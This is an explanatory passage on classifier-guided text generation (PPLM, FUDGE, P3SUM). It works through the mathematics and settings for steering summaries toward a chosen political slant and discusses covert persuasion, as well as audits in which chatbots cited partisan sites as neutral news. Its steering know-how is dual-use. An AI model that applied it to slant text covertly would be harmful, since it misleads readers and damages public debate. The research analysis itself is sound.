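# Steering generated text toward a political slant with a classifier's gradients, and the risks for news and public debate

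## Political slant in news text and the worry about automating it

Classifier guidance steers what a language model, called the generator, writes. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, scores the draft while the generator is still producing it, and those scores alter the generator's choice of words. An operator can make the output more cheerful with a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, or move it along the political spectrum with a bias classifier, which sorts news articles into left, centre and right. The generator does not need to be retrained.

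The clearest case in news is the summariser in *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which uses a bias classifier to keep a summary's political leaning the same as the article's. In their ethics statement, the researchers warned that the same method could steer summaries towards hyperpartisan extremes and so deepen polarisation. However, a steerable summariser would damage public life only after several further steps, some of which have little to do with machine learning.

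### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A generator works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which softmax turns the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 into probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Anyone who can add to a logit can therefore change how often a word appears. Adding 2 to the fourth logit, for example, would raise that token's probability from 0.10 to 0.45.

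Autoregressive generators produce one token at a time without revising earlier ones. P3SUM uses a diffusion language model, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage over many steps. Both kinds of model compute a logit for every possible token at each position.

A classifier also produces probabilities, but over a few labels instead of a whole vocabulary. For example, a bias classifier might give an article 0.2 for left, 0.5 for centre and 0.3 for right. Its developers train it on labelled texts.

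Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple classifier that scores film reviews by adding up weighted evidence. Each positive word, such as "great" or "enjoyable", adds 2.5 to the score for the positive label, each negative word subtracts 5.0, and a few other features have a small effect. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.70 to the positive label for a sample review with three positive words and two negative ones.

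The gradient shows how to change the input to raise that probability. It lists how fast the chosen output rises when each part of the input increases slightly, and together these entries point in the direction of steepest increase. In the review classifier, the entry for negative words is twice the size of the entry for positive words and has the opposite sign, so removing a negative word raises the probability more than adding a positive one. With everything else unchanged, adding one positive word raises it from 0.70 to about 0.97, and removing one negative word raises it above 0.99.

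Classifier guidance uses gradients to adjust the text while the classifier's weights stay fixed, whereas engineers usually use them in training to adjust the weights while the text stays fixed. A modern bias classifier is a large neural network with no readable list of good and bad words, but guidance uses the same kind of calculation. The gradient points towards whatever raises the probability of the label, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true.

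### Slant and framing

Slanted news seldom needs a false statement. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) illustrate this in *The Market for News* with an invented example, in which the American government announces that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. A newspaper could report that in one sentence. It could also run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", say that the number of unemployed grew by 200,000 and the rate reached 6.3 percent, quote an economist who blames the administration, and print a photograph of a queue for benefits. Or it could run the headline "Turnaround in Sight", say that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percent, and quote a Wall Street strategist who thinks it a good time to buy shares.

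All three reports are accurate. The gloomy one leaves out the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how small the rise was, and the cheerful one leaves out the level. Both quote respectable authorities without mentioning that equally respectable ones might read the figures the other way.

Slant is the political leaning of a text, as labelled by a bias classifier or human readers. Framing is the choice of facts, emphasis and wording that produces it. The survey *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023), following the communication scholar Robert Entman, treats framing as a writer's deliberate attempt to draw a certain reaction from the reader. It is better to drop the condition of intent for machine-written text, because a summariser can leave out a fact, such as a starting rate, without anyone having wanted it to, and the reader gets the same impression as if the omission were deliberate.

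Real coverage is slanted in the same ways as the invented kind. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) compare three opening paragraphs about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* led with commanders who vowed that the killings would serve as a lesson, and with Iraqis who disputed the death toll. Al Jazeera's English site wrote that the commanders had admitted to having no proof, and that the only bodies at the local hospital were civilians. Besides selection and wording, the openings differ in how far each outlet treats the army as a credible source.

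A single phrase can indicate political slant. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the 2005 record of speeches in the US Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other. "Death tax" was strongly Republican and "estate tax" strongly Democratic, though both name the same tax. They then counted such phrases in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers and placed each paper according to which party's speech it resembled. They note that this scale has no natural zero, so it can place one paper to the left or right of another but can't show that either is "less slanted". Likewise, a bias classifier's "centre" label marks a position on a scale and doesn't guarantee that a text is accurate or complete.

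Checking facts will not detect slant. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic factuality test on four summarisers, including P3SUM, and the scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they also found that existing systems picked out certain sides of an argument, so a summary could give a partial picture of an article even if every statement in it matched the article.

### Open persuasion, editorial lines and covert persuasion

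Slant is normal in political writing, and much of it is harmless because the reader knows what it is. A campaign leaflet names the party behind it and openly seeks votes. A newspaper's declared editorial line is a milder case, since regular readers know roughly where the paper stands and can allow for it. Under Britain's Editors' Code, set out in *The Code in full*, papers may editorialise and campaign if they distinguish comment and conjecture from fact and take care not to publish misleading or distorted information. A second British code, the *Standards Code*, also lets publishers be partisan if they do not distort the facts.

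Covert persuasion is an attempt to change someone's view while hiding its purpose or source from them. It differs from open persuasion in what the reader has been told, and the text may be identical. The headline "Recession Fears Grow" is open persuasion in an opposition party's newsletter and an editorial line in a paper known to dislike the government. The same words are covert persuasion in an app that promises neutral summaries but has been set by its owner to favour the opposition without telling readers. Classifier guidance is not inherently covert, since an operator could print "summarised from a conservative perspective" at the top of every item.

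The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest, because an outlet's reputation is only a rough guide to the slant of any one article. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the slant of individual articles and found that the gap between what Republicans and Democrats consume on Facebook was 53 percent larger than outlet-level measures imply. Readers who adjust for an outlet's reputation may therefore still misjudge how slanted an article is.

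Disclosure also gives readers some power over the publisher. In the newspaper study, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a paper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 3 percent of its circulation. That loss is small, and it occurs only because readers can notice the change, so a publisher would avoid it if they could not perceive the slant.

AI-written news answers already cite partisan sites without identifying them as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sites. Of 168 answers by seven chatbots to election questions, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site that presented itself as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026)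 excerpts a *Politico* article in which two news researchers described voters as receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The audit is not evidence that anyone had steered the chatbots, with a classifier or otherwise.

### The worry as a chain of claims

Put in full, the worry about automated slant consists of four claims:

1. An operator can push text to a chosen slant cheaply.
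2. Readers do not notice.
3. Exposure to the text changes their views.
4. This happens at a scale that harms public debate.

The claims are separable, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the next. They are also not equally necessary. Readers might notice a slant and shift their views anyway, as they presumably sometimes do with campaign leaflets. In that case the worry about persuasion would remain, but the worry about covert persuasion would be weaker.

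Judging whether steering is cheap and effective requires looking at the mathematics of guidance, tests of steered text, and tests of the bias classifiers themselves. The classifiers need their own tests because researchers usually use one to measure the slant of steered text, and a changed label does not prove that a human reader would see a different leaning. The cost of slanting mattered before language models existed. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of the news market requires that papers face a cost that grows with the square of the slant. This cost may come from readers, who dislike blatant distortion, or from the supply side. Automation can lower the cost of producing slanted copy, but it does not reduce readers' dislike of obvious slant, so it matters a great deal whether they notice it.

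Testing whether readers notice the slant in steered text requires showing steered and unsteered versions to people who do not know which is which, and asking them. The results will probably vary with readers' politics. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite in their work on reputation, nearly 30 percent of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15 percent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were more than 35 percent of liberals and less than 20 percent of conservatives. If people treat agreement with their own beliefs as a sign of quality, they may see a summary that leans their way as a good summary, and an average detection rate across all readers would hide this. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also predicts little bias in weather or sports forecasts, where the outcome soon exposes a bad report,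 and more in coverage of a foreign war or the effects of a tax, where the truth may emerge late or not at all.

Testing whether slanted text changes readers' views requires a randomised experiment, which assigns readers to different versions by chance and then compares their opinions, preferably again some weeks later. A survey showing that readers of right-leaning text hold right-leaning views is not enough, because publishers cater to the audience they have. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant across American newspapers. They also cite several earlier studies in which news content affected political attitudes and outcomes, so it is plausible that steered text could change views too. However, those studies concerned conventional news media and do not establish how large the effect of a few steered summaries would be.

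Scale is the hardest of the four to establish. Audits of deployed systems can show what people receive, and records of covert campaigns can show who has tried to exploit those systems. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit in which six language models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers found no clear preference for any parliamentary party, although Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender. Such an audit does not measure how many people read the text or how it affects them.

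Harm to public debate also depends on how slants are distributed across outlets. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that when readers disagree with one another, competing papers slant in opposite directions, and a conscientious person who reads several can get a fairly accurate picture. Gentzkow and Shapiro add that rivals can expose each other's distortions, but that this check may fail if one owner controls all the outlets, even when there are many. If a hundred small publishers steered their summaries in different directions, the result would be unpleasant but familiar. By analogy with the single owner, it would be worse if all hundred relied on one steered summariser, because readers who compared their summaries would find them in agreement.

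## How a classifier's gradient changes the words a model writes

Classifier guidance rests on Bayes' rule, which is centuries older than language models. Write x for a text and a for an attribute that an operator wants, such as the label "right". A generator supplies p(x), the probability that it produces the text x. A classifier supplies p(a|x), the probability of the label given the text. The operator wants p(x|a), the probability of each text among those that carry the label. Bayes' rule connects the three:

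p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the share of the generator's ordinary output that carries the label. It is the same for every text, so it does not affect their relative probabilities, and the rule shortens to p(x|a) ∝ p(x)p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". A text has a high probability under this formula only if it is both plausible as ordinary output and likely to get the label. Combining the generator and the classifier therefore produces a generator of right-leaning text without training a third model.

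Drawing text from that third model is the hard part. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible passages of twenty tokens, and no computer can score them all. An operator could let the generator write many drafts and keep those with the wanted label, but this wastes nearly all the work if the label is rare. Gradients offer a shortcut. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

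log p(x|a) = log p(x) + log p(a|x) − log p(a)

The last term is constant, so the direction that improves the whole is the sum of two directions, one towards ordinary text and one towards the label.

### Plug and Play Language Models, step by step

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) turned this into a working method, PPLM, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, by adapting an earlier technique for generating images. They generated text with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an autoregressive model from OpenAI. Their sentiment classifier was a single layer that took GPT-2's internal values as input and had roughly a thousand parameters per label.

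The method alters GPT-2's stored history, H. For every token so far, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To compute the next token, the network compares the current position with all the keys and blends the values according to how well their keys match. Earlier words influence later ones only through H, so altering it changes what comes next without changing the model's weights or the text already written.

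For each new token, PPLM goes through three steps:

1. In a forward pass, GPT-2 processes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token. The classifier then computes p(a|x), the probability of the wanted label.
2. In a backward pass, the program computes the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to H and shifts H a short way along it. It does this 3 to 10 times, with a fresh gradient each time.
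3. GPT-2 runs again with the shifted history. This gives new logits and new probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them.

The update in the second step is:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

ΔH is the total shift so far and starts at zero for each token. The gradient g is taken with respect to ΔH, and ‖g‖ is its length. The step size α sets how far each update moves, so it serves as the control strength λ. The exponent γ sets how much the gradient's length affects the step. If γ were 0, a longer gradient would produce a longer step. For sentiment, the researchers set γ to 1, so every step has length α, whether the label's probability is 0.05 or 0.95.

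A random choice of one token has no gradient, so PPLM instead gives the classifier a blend of all the candidate next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

The classifier can also be as simple as a word list. To steer towards a topic, the researchers replaced p(a|x) with the summed probability of the words on a list, such as "telescope" and "hypothesis" for science. GPT-2 also produced related words that were not on the list. Later researchers steered news headlines by similarly adjusting a model's internal state.

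### A worked example with two names for one tax

In the congressional record that Gentzkow and Shapiro searched, House Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times. Republicans said "estate tax" 46 times, compared with 195 for Democrats. Going by these counts alone, Republicans accounted for 91 percent of the uses of "death tax" and 19 percent of the uses of "estate tax". Researchers still measure slant from such phrases. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) applies an updated version of the method to Reddit comments.

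Suppose only these two phrases can come next in a generator's text. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat each phrase as one token and apply the gradient directly to the logits rather than to the stored history.

**The generator.** "Estate tax" has logit 1 and "death tax" has logit 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 2.718/3.718 = 0.731 and 1/3.718 = 0.269.

**The classifier.** A toy bias classifier gives "estate tax" a weight of −2 and "death tax" a weight of +2. Its score s is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the phrase's probability:

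s = (−2 × 0.731) + (2 × 0.269) = −0.924

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the score into a probability, so P(right) = 0.284. If the text were certain to contain "death tax", P(right) would be 0.88, and with "estate tax" it would be 0.12. These figures are fairly close to the 91 and 19 percent in the congressional counts.

Log P(right) rises with s at a rate of 1 − P(right) = 0.716. In turn, s rises with the logit of "death tax" at a rate of 4 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.786, where 4 is the distance between the two weights. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient's entry for "death tax", +0.563. The entry for "estate tax" is −0.563, because one phrase loses whatever probability the other gains.

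**The step.** The program multiplies the gradient by λ and adds the result to the logits.

| λ | Logit of "estate tax" | Logit of "death tax" | Probability of "death tax" | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 26.9% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.563 | 53.1% | 0.53 |
| 3 | −0.689 | 1.689 | 91.5% | 0.84 |

At λ = 1 the two phrases are about equally likely, and at λ = 3 the conservative phrase appears about nine times in ten. Setting λ back to 0 restores the generator's original behavior exactly.

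Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for these numbers. Multiplying each phrase's original probability by its P(right) gives 0.269 × 0.88 = 0.237 for "death tax" and 0.731 × 0.12 = 0.087 for "estate tax". Dividing each by their sum gives 73 and 27 percent, the original odds reversed. A λ of about 1.8 would produce the same result in one step, but an operator can set λ higher than the formula justifies. A λ of 3 goes well past the benchmark and makes the output more lopsided than a fair sample of right-leaning text would be, at least by this classifier's standard.

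Several small steps also have a different effect from one large step. Three steps of λ = 1, with the gradient recomputed each time, raise the probability of "death tax" to 53, then 74, then 81 percent, while one large step raises it to 91.5 percent. The small steps get shorter because the gradient shrinks as P(right) rises, which a single large step doesn't account for. PPLM's setting of γ = 1 prevents this shortening by keeping every step the same length.

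### Why the gradient alone produces nonsense

A classifier learns from texts that people wrote, so its scores for strings that nobody would write are unreliable, and some are very high. The film-review classifier described earlier, for example, would give a near-perfect score to the word "great" repeated forty times. Gradient steps lead towards such strings because the gradient contains no information about whether a string is normal language. Dathathri and colleagues warned that without a restraint their method would quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", like the meaningless images that some image classifiers label with great confidence.

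PPLM therefore uses the original generator as a restraint in two ways. The first is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. At each update, the program raises the label's probability while trying to keep the KL divergence between the shifted and original next-word probabilities small. The researchers gave this penalty a weight of 0.01.

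The second restraint, fusion, comes after the updates. The program blends the two sets of probabilities:

p(final) ∝ p(shifted)^0.9 × p(original)^0.1

The exponents sum to 1, and values between 0.8 and 0.95 for the first one worked well. Fusion hardly affects words that were already plausible before the updates, but it makes absurd ones less likely. If the updates raise a word's probability from one in a million to 50 percent against a single normal rival, fusion cuts it to about 20 percent. In the tax example at λ = 3, fusion lowers "death tax" only from 91.5 to 88.5 percent.

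Both restraints keep text close to ordinary language, but ordinary language contains many partisan phrases. "Death tax" is normal English, for example, so restraints that prevent gibberish do little to prevent political slant.

More recent work confirms that a classifier's score can rise without the text meeting the requirement. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, optimised a model's internal code against classifiers without restraint and got repetitive or off-topic text that matched the requested attributes no better than chance. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026), guidance raised the best classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, yet none of the output complied on tests that required a strict data format. A format is a harsher test than a slant because one misplaced bracket means failure, but the classifier's score did not reveal that failure.

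### What the 2019 tests found

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on topics and sentiment, not on political leaning. For topics, they generated 420 passages from 20 opening phrases and seven word lists. For sentiment, they generated 45 passages for each of two labels, very positive and very negative, from 15 opening phrases. Human annotators judged whether each passage had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it.

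The researchers also separated the gradient from ranking, a method that needs no gradient. In ranking, the program writes ten drafts and keeps those the classifier scores highest.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
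| Gradient and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Nearly all of the shift toward a chosen topic came from the gradient, with little loss of fluency. Politics was among the easiest topics to control, with 71.7 percent of passages on topic when the gradient was used alone. That figure measures only whether a passage was about politics, and the word list for the topic included terms from both sides, such as "liberalism" and "conservatism".

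For sentiment, ranking alone did slightly better than the gradient alone and left the text more fluent. Most of the gradient's average gain came from very positive passages, which rose from 3.7 to 41.5 percent, while very negative ones rose only from 34.8 to 37.8. With a classifier for clickbait, headlines that tease readers into clicking, the gradient alone scored 33.3 percent, a little below plain GPT-2's 36.3, and combining it with ranking scored 60.7.

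Political slant probably falls between topic and style. It has a vocabulary, as a topic does, that a gradient can directly make more likely, but it also depends on emphasis and omission, as style does. When PPLM steered style, much of its success came from picking the best of ten drafts.

The same method can also steer text away from what the classifier detects. By reversing the gradient of a toxicity classifier, PPLM cut the share of toxic output from 63.6 to 4.6 percent on prompts designed to provoke it. The PPLM paper acknowledges that nearly the same mechanism could make text more toxic. The P3SUM paper's warning about partisan summaries makes the same point about political slant.

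These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they compare steered text with a weak baseline. Annotators rated unsteered GPT-2's fluency at only about 3.6 out of 5.

### Control against fluency

Stronger steering eventually ruins the text. Dathathri and colleagues steered a passage beginning "The potato" towards science at increasing step sizes, keeping everything else the same. At 0.0001, the passage is a bland description of an edible plant. At 0.01, the usual setting, it cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found potatoes to be toxic. At 0.05, it repeats the word "experiment" over and over after the first sentence, and at 0.1 it contains little besides that word.

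The passage at 0.01 deserves more attention than the ones that collapse into repetition, because it reads smoothly but the Johns Hopkins study it describes appears to be invented. The classifier rewarded words associated with science, and a made-up finding contains many of them. Anyone would notice the word "experiment" fifty times in a row, but a reader would have to look up the study to find that something was wrong.

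Operators have several ways to get more control for the same loss of fluency. Dathathri and colleagues found that stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens prevented much of the repetition, because the opening had already set the course of the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) studies activation steering, which adds a precomputed direction to a model's internal values. It reports that steering only a random fraction of the tokens kept most of the effect and improved the balance between control and fluency, although the tests covered only toxicity and emotion.

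Where the push is applied also matters. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) uses gradient ascent on log p(a|z), where z is a compressed description of a model's internal values, and keeps the weights of newer open-weight models fixed. It compares pushing on the main stream of values through the network with pushing on the queries, the values that determine which earlier words the network draws on. On a route-planning task, stronger pushes on the main stream increasingly distorted the next-word probabilities while bringing smaller and smaller gains in success. Pushes on the queries achieved similar control with much less distortion. The trade-off between control and distortion therefore persists in newer models, but it has become less severe.

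How bad the trade-off looks also depends on which classifier scores the text. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to a chatbot. The classifier that supplied the gradients labeled 73 percent of the replies as having the wanted attribute, but separate classifiers trained on other data labeled 50 percent that way. The gap suggests that part of the apparent control was specific to the classifier used for steering.

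Fluency scores can also mislead. Many researchers measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a second language model can easily predict each next word, as it can in repetitive text. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that aggressive steering of one model produced repetitive text with artificially low perplexity, and used a language model to judge quality instead. On a chart of control against perplexity, badly degraded text can therefore look the best.

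PPLM was also slow, because each token needs several forward and backward passes through the network. Madotto and colleagues measured 148.5 seconds per token on a single consumer graphics card. They cut this to 0.123 seconds by training small add-on modules to imitate sample replies written by PPLM. An operator who wants one fixed slant could therefore run PPLM once to produce the samples and, after a little training, generate all later text with the faster module.

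### Steering an unfinished text

PPLM steers text one word at a time, but slant often depends on the whole article, a weakness that changing the step size can't fix.

PPLM's gradient concerns only the next token, so it favours words that sound right-leaning immediately. It is better suited to replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" than to slanting an article by leaving out facts. A classifier cannot detect from the first ten words of the gloomy unemployment story described earlier that the starting rate will never appear. Similarly, an article that opens with critics of a tax may later quote its defenders at equal length.

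Scores for unfinished text may also be unreliable. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a scoring model trained only on complete texts may assign any value to incomplete ones. In an extreme case, it could give every unfinished text a zero and every finished text its correct score, which would fit the training data perfectly but provide no guidance until the last word. The theorem covers models that learn from pairs of better and worse texts. Developers do not usually train bias classifiers this way, but the same problem arises because labels on whole articles do not determine how half a sentence should score. PPLM's sentiment results suggest that scores for unfinished text are somewhat informative in practice, though this is not guaranteed.

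Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, addressed this by training the classifier on unfinished texts. Their classifier estimates whether a text will have the attribute once it is complete, given only its beginning. They then apply Bayes' rule separately at each word:

p(next word | text so far, a) ∝ p(next word | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next word)

The program multiplies two probabilities for each of the 200 most likely next words and needs no gradient. This allows a kind of planning. In one passage steered towards space, the method produced "a mysterious ship" well before "Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but the method produced it because a mysterious ship makes words on the list more likely later.

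On the seven topics from the PPLM tests, human judges found 74 percent of FUDGE's passages on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, and FUDGE's were slightly more fluent. FUDGE generated the full set in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. On a harder task, completing rhymed couplets, FUDGE succeeded 44 percent of the time and PPLM never did. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed there because its classifiers could not extract rhyme and metre from GPT-2's internal values, so the couplets are weak evidence about planning. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes another remedy: scoring an unfinished text by the best ending it could still have.

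An autoregressive model cannot take a word back, even with better forecasts. In the tax example at λ = 1, the program draws "estate tax" 47 percent of the time. PPLM can then change the keys and values that the network stores for the phrase, but the phrase stays in the text, and all further steering has to come from the words that follow. A three-sentence summary may have few words left, and an operator who raises λ to make up for a neutral opening risks the kind of collapse seen in the potato example.

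Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas avoid part of the problem by letting the model write a complete answer first, then adjusting the internal values for the whole sequence together. Liu and colleagues built P3SUM on a diffusion language model, so its bias classifier can score a rough version of the whole text while every word can still change.

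## The plug-and-control design, step by step

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for building P3SUM on a diffusion language model. The bias classifier can score the whole draft at every step, and the model can use existing classifiers without modification, which they call a "plug and control" design.

The paper's illustration of the algorithm shows why scoring the whole draft matters for slant. The article, which the classifier labels centre, describes the divided country that Joe Biden faced after the 2020 election. An early draft of the summary is about how a Republican Senate will limit the president. By the last step, the summary is about sharp differences between men and women in the exit polls. The two versions select different facts from the article, so swapping one phrase for another would not produce that change. An autoregressive generator that had opened with the Senate could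 not have gone back to replace it.

### Representing words so that they can carry noise

Adding noise to an image is easy because a pixel is a number. A vocabulary has nothing halfway between "estate" and "death", so text needs another representation. Earlier diffusion models for text used characters, bits or embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network). A classifier built for ordinary tokens could not take these as input, so anyone who wanted to steer the model had to train a new classifier.

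P3SUM adopted its representation from *SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022), which turns each token into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The token itself gets +K and all the others get −K. With K = 5 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the word "tax" becomes a list with +5 in one place and −5 everywhere else. Softmax then gives "tax" a probability about 22,000 times that of any other token. Because the vocabulary is so large, this is only about 30 percent of the total, but each other token gets a tiny fraction of one percent.

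In training, the program blends these clean scores, S(0), with random noise, ε:

S(t) = √ā(t) · S(0) + √(1 − ā(t)) · ε

The noise has a standard deviation of K, so it is as large as the scores. ā(t) falls from near 1 at small t, where the text is almost clean, to near 0 at large t, where it is almost pure noise. Halfway along the schedule that Han and colleagues use, ā is 0.5. The right token's score then averages 3.5 and a wrong token's averages −3.5, but with this much noise more than a thousand wrong tokens will score above 3.5. At that point the generator can't identify the right token from the list alone and has to infer it from the rest of the passage. It learns to do so by recovering the original tokens from many noisy copies.

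When the trained generator writes, it outputs scores at each step for its best guess at the clean text. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and the classifier receives these probabilities instead of the noise. Normally a classifier begins by looking up each token's embedding in a table. With a set of probabilities, it takes a weighted average instead:

input at one position = sum over all tokens of (probability of the token × its embedding)

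If the guess is 60 percent "estate" and 40 percent "death", the classifier's input is an average of the two words' embeddings, weighted 60 to 40. This requires a small change to the code but leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. Like PPLM's blend of candidate words, the average makes a gradient possible.

The design is weakest in the early drafts, when the generator is still unsure of nearly every word. An average of hundreds of embeddings resembles nothing in the classifier's training data. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* that a scorer's gradient becomes less reliable as the generator's uncertainty grows. Still, steering with plain averages gave higher top scores in their tests than generating four texts and picking the best, so the averages evidently contain some usable information.

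To test their design, Han and colleagues downloaded a popular sentiment classifier that other developers had trained on tweets, and used it to steer 600 passages towards a positive or negative tone. That classifier rated 99.0 percent of the 50-token passages as having the intended sentiment. A separate classifier trained on Yelp reviews put the figure at 94.1 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for PPLM in figures taken from earlier work. The five-point gap between the two classifiers is much smaller than the one Madotto and colleagues found when they applied PPLM to a chatbot.

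SSD-LM only partly avoids the autoregressive problem because it generates text in blocks of 25 tokens and can't revise a block after starting the next. P3SUM instead refines the entire summary together.

### P3SUM's loop

The program keeps the article fixed and fills the summary with random scores. It then repeats four steps, with t counting down from 1,000. Below, G is the generator, y is the target label and f(y | text) is the classifier's score for that label.

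1. The generator predicts the clean summary. Its input is the average of the current noisy scores and its own previous prediction, which helps to keep successive drafts consistent:

   P(t) = G((S(t+1) + P(t+1)) / 2)

2. The classifier scores this prediction, and the program adds λ times the gradient:

   C(t) = P(t) + λ · ∇f(y | softmax(P(t)))

3. The program projects the result back to clean scores. At each position it draws one token according to the steered probabilities, gives that token +K and gives every other token −K. The draw covers only the likeliest tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability. The result is R(t).

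4. The program adds fresh noise, a little less than in the previous round:

   S(t) = √ā(t) · R(t) + √(1 − ā(t)) · ε

After the last round, the summary consists of the highest-scoring token at each position.

The projection in the third step can hide how close a decision was. Suppose the generator favours "estate" over "death" by 73 to 27 percent, and the gradient moves the odds to about even. If the draw then picks "death", that word gets +5 and "estate" gets −5. The fourth step adds noise that partly obscures both scores, and in the next round the generator predicts the position again from the article and the rest of the draft. "Estate" can come back if the context favours it, but "death" is more likely to stay if the gradient has meanwhile moved other parts of the summary in the same direction. The steering therefore works by shifting the odds in a long series of provisional draws, each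 of which affects the next prediction for the whole text.

PPLM needed a penalty and a blending step to keep its output close to normal language. P3SUM's formulas contain neither. It relies instead on the generator's fresh prediction in each round and on a rule that excludes unlikely tokens from the draw. But the program applies that rule after adding the gradient, so a large enough λ can make an absurd word likely enough to qualify.

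### The settings, and why λ is 4,000

Liu and colleagues used a generator that is small by current standards and ran it on a server with a Tesla V100, a graphics card from 2017.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Generator | RoBERTa-base, 125 million parameters |
| Fine-tuning on summaries | 20,000 steps |
| Rounds of refinement | 1,000 |
| Maximum length of summary | 120 tokens |
| K | 5 |
| Control strength λ | 4,000 |

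They chose two of these values by trial. They tested between 1,000 and 8,000 rounds, and the summaries kept the article's slant best at 1,000. They also tested λ between 1,000 and 9,000. The best value was 4,000, and above it the control weakened and the text began to degenerate.

P3SUM's λ of 4,000 is far larger than the values of 1 and 3 in the tax example, but it multiplies much smaller gradient entries. The gradient in the tax example had two entries, one for each phrase, and both phrases were already fairly likely. P3SUM's gradient has an entry for each of about 50,000 tokens at each of up to 120 positions, or about six million in all, and most of these tokens are very unlikely, which makes their entries smaller. If "death tax" had started with a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 26.9 percent, the classifier's score would have risen with that phrase's logit at a rate of 0.004 instead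 of 0.786, about 200 times more slowly. The label of a whole summary may also depend only slightly on any one word. For an entry of 0.0001, a λ of 4,000 shifts the token's logit by only 0.4.

The right λ also depends on the scorer. Han and colleagues tried values of 100, 500 and 2,000 with their sentiment classifier. Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, used the same kind of representation, also with K = 5, but got their best results at 0.25 with a scorer that outputs an open-ended number instead of a probability. Values of λ are comparable only within one pairing of generator and classifier, so P3SUM's steering is not 16,000 times stronger than TESS 2's just because its λ is 16,000 times larger. An operator who changes the generator or the classifier has to search for a good value again. A regulator could not set one maximum λ for all systems, because the same value can have almost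 no effect in one system and ruin the output of another.

### How ready-made the classifier can be

Liu and colleagues write that P3SUM can accept "any off-the-shelf political bias classifier", but they add in a footnote that they assume the classifier and generator share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and numbers them. At each position in the text, the generator outputs about 50,000 probabilities, one for each token. The classifier uses them to compute a weighted average of the embeddings in its own table, matching each probability to an embedding by token number. If token 8,000 is "tax" in one tokenizer and "river" in the other, the average is meaningless. Two tokenizers may also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the positions no longer line up.

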